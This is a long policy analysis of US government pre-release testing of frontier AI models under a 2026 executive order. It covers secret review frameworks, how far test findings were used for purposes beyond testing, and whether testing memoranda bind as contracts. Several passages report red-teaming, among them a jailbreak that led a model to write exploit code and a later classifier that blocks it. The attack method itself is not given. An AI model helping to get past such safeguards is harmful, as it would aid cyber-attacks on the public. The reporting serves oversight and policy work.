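The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, noted that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. It came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

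The two reasons would justify halts of different lengths. If the halt was due to the transition to a new system, publication should resume once that system is working, though the halt still seemed to be largely in force five months later. Concern about misuse could justify an indefinite halt, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

Concern about misuse is a strong reason to withhold an attack that still works, but a weaker reason to withhold all test results. The 2024 reports had shown that an institute could publish scores without instructions. Even so, a would-be hacker can use a score alone to choose a model. Under the new order, the government also compares models' cyber capabilities with a classified threshold. If CAISI published detailed scores for models on both sides of that threshold, outsiders could start to work out what it is. Neither risk applies to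 every subject CAISI tests.

In his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests, and that the DeepSeek reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the administration's aims, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he objected to losing the public research. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which left the administration to decide how much to publish. Budd also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so even the company that built a model may have to wait for the results.

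The pause did not extend to sharing within the government. According to Gizmodo, officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by the month before the pause, and in the months after it the White House drew closer to CAISI's staff. The government was also getting information in new ways. On October 9, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the administration discussed the rules for its new reviews with leading AI companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish the details.

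These changes give agencies more ways to share results within government, but they don't show how many results were shared. A taskforce can gain members and still share less with each of them. When a finding is more dangerous, officials have more reason to brief the agencies that defend against the threat and, for the same security reasons, less reason to publish it. As models become more capable, officials may therefore share more within government while telling the public less.

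An instruction from the White House doesn't bind UK AISI, which published its account of unauthorised actions by AI agents after the American halt. Joint findings are more difficult, because if UK AISI published one that Washington wanted to keep private, the US institute might share less with it next time. The 2024 reports appeared when both governments wanted to publicise the partnership, so they don't show what happens when only one wants to publish.

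Developers benefit in some ways when less is published, since a bad result won't reach their customers or competitors. OpenAI nevertheless asked policymakers in 2026 to give CAISI more money and support. Publication also lets a company see what the government concluded about its model and challenge any mistakes. If the report circulates only among agencies, the company may not know there is anything to correct.

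## What does the 2026 executive order say about government use of unreleased models?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a way for the government to examine powerful AI models before their developers release them. It seems to be the only public US document on frontier models that provides for conditions on the government's "use" of them. The order left those conditions to a framework that officials finished two months later and have refused to publish.

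### What section 3 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is a three-page order mainly about cyber security. Section 3 gave the secretaries of the Treasury, defence and homeland security 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for access. The defence secretary had to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and all three had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

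The testing process is classified. Officials use it to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, and probably also to whether a particular model passes it. The Office of Senator Budd reads it more broadly, to include decisions on sharing assessments, presumably because the clause just before it is about sharing. On any of these readings, the official with the most say over which models the government reviews also runs an intelligence agency that could use a model that is good at hacking.

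Under section 3(b), developers can ask whether a model in development is covered and can give the government access to it. They can also help officials choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the partners' access. The order does not describe this access as exclusive, although Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in its lawsuit over the framework, does. Nothing in section 3 stops a developer from letting UK AISI test a model during the same 30 days. The order also does not require officials to delete the model or their findings when the 30 days end.

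Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licensing system. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. A developer can therefore, in principle, refuse access until it gets the limits on use it wants.

In practice, a developer's bargaining position is weaker. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, a person familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".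 A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not bargain hard over a clause on how the government can use its models.

### How to read the word "use"

The order makes the government's access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks a model. The quoted words can be grouped in at least three ways, and the grouping affects what the limit on use would cover.

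| Grouping | What the "use" requirements would cover |
|---|---|
| Protection of four things, then use, then nondisclosure | The government's use of the model and whatever comes with it |
| Protection, use and nondisclosure, each applied to all four subjects | The use of material in any of the four categories, such as confidential documents |
| Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, then protection, use and nondisclosure of intellectual property | Only the use of the developer's intellectual property |

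The second grouping is the least likely, because a "cybersecurity use requirement" makes little sense. Grammar doesn't settle which of the other two is right. The first would be better for a developer, since it could stop an agency from using the model for the agency's own tasks. Under the third, officials might argue that running a model for 30 days doesn't affect the developer's intellectual property as long as nobody copies the model.

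Test results are at risk under every reading, because the requirements apply to access to models and the clause does not mention what officials learn from that access. A working attack that NSA staff devised would probably not be the developer's intellectual property either.

Summaries of the order omitted the word "use" or made its meaning unclear. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protections, but left out use and nondisclosure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) kept "use" but dropped the comma before it, producing a "protection use" requirement. Summaries always leave out details, so this is only slight evidence that readers thought the word unimportant.

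Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text of an earlier draft, which Trump decided at the last minute not to sign in May. That draft has the identical phrase, so the word was not a late mistake. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and officials cut that to 30 without changing the conditions. They may have considered the conditions settled, or nobody may have argued about them.

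### Whose use, for what, and who would enforce a limit

The order gives access to "the Federal Government" and does not name a recipient agency. A real limit on use would have to specify whether the NSA, the Treasury and a purchasing office may all use a model in the same way.

Section 3(b) gives a purpose for the trusted partners' access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure, but gives none for the government's access. In a social media post on the day of the signing, quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said developers would share their models to help secure critical infrastructure and "strengthen the government's own cyber defenses". The post describes a defensive purpose but doesn't bind any agency.

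Cyber defence can also involve much more than testing. Section 2 tells officials to help agencies, state governments and operators such as rural hospitals get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also created a clearinghouse, launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, which finds flaws in software and coordinates repairs. Protect Democracy says it uses frontier AI tools for this. If an agency scanned its own networks with a model it had received for review and repaired the flaws it found, that would probably serve the order's aims, but the agency would have used the developer's product for a job that customers normally pay for.

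Offensive use is a harder case. The Congressional Research Service interprets the review window as time for agencies to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Section 3 has no wording that allows laboratory tests of whether a model could break into a foreign network but forbids intelligence operations that use the model to break into one, unless the "use" requirements make that distinction.

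The order directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers", so companies had some say in which requirements were appropriate. It did not assign anyone to settle later disputes over whether a particular use was allowed.

A developer would have trouble taking such a dispute to court because, under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its staff. A company could not sue merely because an agency had ignored the order's requirements on use, and would need some other basis, such as a separate agreement with enforceable terms. Presidents put this provision in almost every executive order, so it doesn't suggest that Trump had developers in mind. The president could discipline an official who broke the requirements, but he could also rewrite the order.

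### What is known of the framework

Officials finished the framework on time. Bot Mutiny reports that the government's index of withheld records lists a document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026.

Few people outside the government have read the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios. White House staff presented the final text to companies, including Microsoft, on August 4, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. The Axios and Semafor accounts are compatible if the draft changed or if only a few people at each company had read it.

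Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that attendees at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely on memory since. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they agreed to the arrangement. It is unclear whether anyone signed anything. A company without a copy of the rules would find it hard to show that an agency had broken one.

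*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest description of the framework's contents, based on what people briefed on the meetings told Axios. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. These criteria are looser than the order's, which based coverage on cyber capabilities alone. One source said the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they will know a new frontier model when they make one.

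During the 30 days, the framework restricts which employees can use a model. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The models are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them. Axios used the word "stored", which suggests that the government would hold a copy of a model's weights, though it could also refer to a secure area of the developer's own servers. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would make the tests more relevant to the released product and the models more useful to anyone who wanted to use them for purposes other than testing.

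These reported terms restrict who can use a model and where, but not for what purpose. Logs could help enforce a limit on purpose if they record what each person asked the model to do, but a list of names and times would show only that an analyst had used it.

Axios wrote on August 3, the day before the meeting, that the framework was "supposed to spell out" the order's requirements, including those on use. Because the sentence predates the meeting and closely follows the order's wording, it isn't evidence that the framework includes terms on use. No later account describes any, though attendees may have forgotten them or not thought them worth mentioning. The framework is also only seven pages long, so officials may have left such terms to separate agreements with each developer.

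A month after the meeting, Axios' sources still didn't know who has access to the models or who reviews them. If people involved in the process didn't know, the framework probably doesn't clearly specify who may use the models.

The White House had not released the text of the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30, the government refused to hand over the framework itself. The text does not seem to have become public since.

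### The case for secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Changes were under discussion, but agencies often publish rules they expect to revise, and companies were already submitting models.

National security is a good reason to hide the tests and the threshold. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted this in a comment to The Daily Signal but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy made a similar point, noting that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

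In court, the government warned that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage" to national security, although the White House official had earlier hinted that the text was unclassified. Parts of the text may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes permit.

The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies give to the government. Under that act, agencies may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and the investigation of certain crimes. Any developer submissions under the framework that fall within the act would therefore already have a statutory limit on use. A jailbreak that a developer reported might qualify as threat information. An unreleased model, or an attack that the government's own testers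 found, almost certainly wouldn't. Bot Mutiny's list of grounds does not explain how the act applies to the framework.

These reasons are weak grounds for withholding the terms on use. If the framework limits agencies to testing, publishing that limit would not help a foreign spy. A description of where the models are kept might help one, but officials could redact it. The government maintains that it can't reasonably separate any part of the document for release.

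On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for the White House AI framework to be made public, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some portions might need to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

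### The questions critics have asked

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, offered a test for the framework the day after the August meeting. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions, she wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026):

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
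- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

De Mooy considers reviews before release reasonable in principle but objects to unlimited discretion. To avoid it, she proposes following the example of export control. For decades the government published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware needed a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the framework to specify which capabilities trigger a review in the same way. She also wants a model's release to go ahead by default when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. When she wrote, about 100 organisations had early access, with no published criteria.

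Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), asking which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent after the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. If the framework contained such a ban, officials could have cited it, though a reader without the text can't rule out that they did so privately.

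Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner also gave a hypothetical example of how a president could abuse the choice of partners. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

Both critics concentrate on who gets a model and when. De Mooy's questions do not cover what the government itself may do with a model during the 30 days, or with its findings afterwards. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, came closer to this issue in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* when she said "we wouldn't know" if governments with access to advanced models were using harmful capabilities. De Mooy's remedies would not change that. The annual statistics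 she recommends on the number and length of reviews could be accurate and still leave out an agency's operational use of a model.

### A second directive that wants wide access

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It calls for the "most advanced" frontier models to be "broadly available" to their staff "without delay", through partnerships with AI companies. Staff would use these models in their work, whereas the order gives some officials brief access to a model so that they can assess it.

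The two are consistent if the memorandum concerns models that developers already sell. Some of its text supports this reading. It orders procurement changes that would close the gap between what the public can get and what national security staff can get, which implies that the staff are behind. Its rules on ending contracts also treat testing separately. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can make temporary exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements", among other things. The reported framework also restricts which staff have access and logs their use, so it is poorly suited to making models broadly available.

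Other passages are less reassuring for a developer, because the words "most advanced" and "without delay" aren't limited to released models. The memorandum also tells the NSA's director and others to set up "joint AI data and model exchanges" so that agencies can share models for common missions. An agency that already held an unreleased model, in a secure environment and with cleared staff, could easily follow these instructions by using that model. The exchanges must be "consistent with applicable authorities", which would presumably include any limit on use in a developer's agreement. Without such a limit, an official could argue that using the model for a mission was carrying out the president's policy.

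The NSA's director has duties under both documents. He decides which models are covered, and he helps spread AI through the national security agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center must also partner with developers to protect their technology, and this work may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. A single agency can do all of this properly, but its staff would need a rule on when they may use what they learn from a review in the agency's other work, and no public document contains one.

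The directives also conflict over who controls a model. A developer's main practical safeguard during a test is to host the model itself and cut off access if officials misuse the model. But NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI systems that missions depend on or prevent their use. If an agency began to rely on a model it had received for testing, it would have a reason to resist that safeguard.

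That policy followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum brings testing in-house, where the Biden administration had relied on NIST. He also thinks it leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own rules. A developer seeking a clause that confines unreleased models to testing would be dealing with a government that had recently fought hard against limits on use. However, the dispute concerned models the Pentagon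 was using under contract, so officials wouldn't necessarily reject such a clause.

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which had instructed the US institute to test frontier models and report the risks to the president's national security adviser. The new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department and does not mention the institute. Like the order, it includes a clause denying any enforceable rights. It also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so any instruction on how national security agencies may use unreleased models could be classified.

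## Has information from testing been used for other purposes?

No case reported in 2026 proves that a government used information it received under a testing agreement for anything other than evaluating or repairing a model, but several come close. The US government restricted two models after learning of a jailbreak, asked OpenAI to hold back another, and asked companies to stop a line of research they had told it about. The NSA also reportedly used a restricted model for hacking. In most of these cases, the information or access came from another company, talks with the White House or an early-access programme rather than from a testing agreement.

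The table therefore grades each case twice. "Shown" means documents, on-record statements or several independent reports establish the point. "Plausible" means the known facts are consistent with it but some evidence is missing, and "unsupported" means the published accounts contain no evidence for it.

| Case in 2026 | Did the government use the information or access for another purpose? | Did it come through a testing agreement? |
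|---|---|---|
| Threat of export controls over Anthropic's list of Mythos users, spring | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Shown | Unsupported |
| Lifting of those controls, June 30 | Plausible | Plausible |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | Shown | Plausible |
| Request to pause cryptography research, autumn | Shown | Plausible |
| NSA attacks on its own networks with Mythos, spring | Shown | Unsupported |
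| NSA use of Mythos for offensive hacking, reported in June | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Use of test results for offensive hacking | Unsupported | Unsupported |

### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find and repair flaws in their software. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

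The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while stress-testing Fable after its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. He was one of several technology executives who raised concerns that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026).

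Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the same trigger. Amazon's prompts had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that eight other models could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers very little and seems unlikely to have been the government's only reason.

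Officials were already uneasy about who had Mythos. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list from Anthropic of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

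*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports the White House's claim that it first threatened Anthropic with controls after learning of a foreign company's access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened. If the Post's account is right, Anthropic volunteered information and officials used it as a reason to restrict the company. But the list showed who would receive the model, not how it had performed in tests, and none of these accounts connects it to Anthropic's memorandum with CAISI.

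### What the testers contributed

Government testers examined Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. A Financial Times story, published in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), cites people close to the matter as saying that Commerce Department agencies tested the model and approved it for launch days before the release.

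These accounts come from Anthropic and unnamed people, and CAISI has not published its findings, so an unfavourable result could exist. But according to the public accounts, the department acted against its testers' findings, and Fable would have stayed online if Lutnick had followed the reported approval.

The NSA had a part in the decision. A senior White House official said the agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that summarised Politico's reporting. The NSA already had access to Mythos through Glasswing, but it wouldn't have needed that access to check a jailbreak of Fable, because anyone could use Fable from June 9.

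The government also handled Amazon's finding differently from a normal test result. CAISI had reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI at once, but Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about the hours before the letter. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, while an official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak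 minor and refused to fix it. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

The government restricted a product based on a safety finding from Amazon, a private company that had tested a public model. Amazon's researchers needed no government agreement to test it, and a use restriction in Anthropic's memorandum would almost certainly not have covered their report.

### How Anthropic got its models back

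Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

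CAISI's results may well have influenced the decision to lift the controls. The department that imposed the controls also tested the repair, and it would be odd if the officials responsible had ignored their own testers a second time. But in the remarks Bove quotes, neither Anthropic nor Lutnick gave the tests as the reason. It is also unclear whether CAISI did this work under the memorandum or under a one-off arrangement. If the results did influence the decision, Anthropic benefited from a use other than repair, which a strict limit on use would have prevented.

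When the controls ended, Anthropic made a new commitment to give government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also committed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and supply computing power for government research. Anthropic did not mention any limit on how officials may use what it provides, even though the government had just shut down two of its models over a jailbreak. The omission is weak evidence about the terms, since the company was announcing a reconciliation.

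### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House offices run by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day and gave access to around 20 companies.

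Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which the company confirmed that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". The government had therefore used information OpenAI gave it before the release to influence that release.

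The administration reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. In OpenAI's own tests on Firefox and Chrome, the strongest version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI concluded that it fell short of its "Critical" level for cyber risk, as Fortune (2026) reported.

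CAISI tested GPT 5.6 during its limited release, while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration then gave OpenAI a "green light" for a wide launch, which took place on July 9. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

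OpenAI's memorandum with CAISI covers access to new models before and after release, so the testing could easily have taken place under it, but none of the accounts confirms this. The accounts also do not establish whether the White House made its request because of something CAISI found or only because of what OpenAI's executives said in meetings.

Whether this counts as another purpose is debatable, because deciding if a model is safe to release is an obvious reason to test it. But in its announcements, NIST describes the agreements' aims as improving products and informing the government, and doesn't mention advice on release. The UK government ruled out any responsibility for release decisions from the start. A company that had agreed to testing on that understanding could reasonably object if a poor result delayed its launch.

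GPT-5.6 may be one of several such cases. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names none of them, apart from discussing the cryptography work, and doesn't explain how the NSA gets the models. His account is hard to reconcile with the White House official's July statement, unless the companies withdrew the models voluntarily after officials objected.

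### The cryptography disclosures

Some of the companies' findings about cryptography are public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

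Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei, who dates the conversations back to the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Reuters reported that Anthropic has been in "a holding pattern" since October and that Google nearly halted its research in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs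 Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether every company had paused.

In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. According to the Financial Times, private findings from OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. On December 5, the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

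The government thus used the disclosures in two ways. It issued the warning, a form of repair on a much larger scale than patching one company's model. It also asked the companies to pause, which was an attempt to control their research. Several news organisations independently reported that request.

Faisal reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking findings and require researchers on sensitive work to hold security clearances. Learning of a weakness before it is repaired would help the agency with both of its jobs, protecting American systems and breaking foreign codes. None of these reports suggests that the agency has used the companies' discoveries to read anyone's messages.

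CAISI was one of the recipients, so the companies may have used the channel that their testing agreements created, though VandeHei doesn't say whether they did. The companies' own researchers made the discoveries, not government testers, so a clause limited to "test results" wouldn't cover them. A clause covering all confidential information a developer shares with CAISI might cover the discoveries, but it would only protect what went to CAISI, and the companies had also told the NSA directly.

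### The NSA's own use of Mythos

The best evidence that an agency used a restricted model for its own work concerns the NSA and Mythos. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had cut Anthropic off in a dispute over contract terms. The NSA was among the first 40 or so organisations in Glasswing. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, it first looked for weaknesses in its own systems and then in Microsoft's.

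In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a security exercise on internal networks. On either account, the NSA was using the model to test its networks, not only to evaluate the model. That fits Glasswing's purpose of letting organisations find and repair their own weaknesses.

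Offensive use would not fit a restriction that limited a model to testing. Shortly after Trump signed the June executive order, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, a summary by Tom's Hardware, says the sources expected the model to be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with any active operation. TechRepublic more cautiously described the agency as only beginning to explore such uses. The engineers' presence suggests that Anthropic knew about the work and had probably agreed to it, perhaps under separate terms.

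*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reported that, after the export controls, some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that the agency's red teams could no longer use the model because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions under other arrangements. The episode suggests that how an agency gets a model can limit what its staff may do with it, at least while the developer can switch the model off.

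None of these accounts says that Anthropic supplied Mythos to the NSA for testing under its agreement with CAISI, or mentions results from CAISI or UK AISI reaching anyone who plans offensive operations. The claim that test results have been used to plan such operations is therefore unsupported.

The absence of known cases is less reassuring here than it would be in most fields. Intelligence agencies classify their operations, and officials who reveal them can go to prison. A target who discovers an intrusion usually can't tell where the attacker learned the method. CAISI has also largely stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't compare techniques found in real attacks with those its testers had already recorded.

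The press soon reported the NSA's use of Mythos, despite the secrecy around it. Many people knew about that use because it involved a famous model, a company's engineers and a public quarrel with the Pentagon. A method of hijacking an AI agent, however, can fit on a page, and only a few people need to know it. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that agencies haven't widely used models supplied for testing in other work, but much weaker evidence that they haven't used the test results for other purposes.

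## How binding is a memorandum of understanding?

If an agency used a developer's secrets for something other than testing, the developer's chance of stopping it or winning compensation would depend partly on whether their memorandum of understanding is a contract. Governments often call a document a "memorandum" because they don't want it to be enforceable, but courts look at what the parties agreed and have sometimes found a contract anyway. In England, a court can forbid someone to use a secret even if there is no contract.

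### The American tests for a contract

An agreement with a US agency is a contract only if it meets four conditions. Both sides must intend to be bound, which they normally show by making and accepting an offer. Each must give something of value. The terms must be definite enough for a court to identify a breach and determine the remedy. The official who signs or approves the agreement must also have actual authority to commit the government. Merely appearing to have authority is not enough, though it often is for a company's employee.

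The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for contract claims against the federal government, applied these tests to three memoranda of understanding in *Total Medical Management, Inc. v. United States* (1997). Total Medical Management, a private health care company, had signed the memoranda with an Army hospital at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The company treated patients at a discount on the military health plan's "current prevailing rate", and the Army provided free space and support staff. When the plan started to cap that rate, the company argued that the memoranda entitled it to payment without the cap. A trial judge agreed, and the company won $57,197.50 plus interest.

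On appeal, the Federal Circuit rejected the government's argument that the memoranda were not enforceable contracts. The signed documents showed offer and acceptance, the discount in return for space and staff was an exchange of value, and the duties were clear enough to enforce. Hospital commanders had authority to sign such agreements with higher-level approval, which they had obtained. The agreements were contracts even though the regulations didn't call them that.

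The company still lost, because federal regulations required the cap and no official had the power to promise more than the regulations allowed. The memoranda were therefore void from the start. A company that deals with an official takes the risk that he is exceeding his authority, even if the official doesn't know it.

### Would the US institute's memoranda pass?

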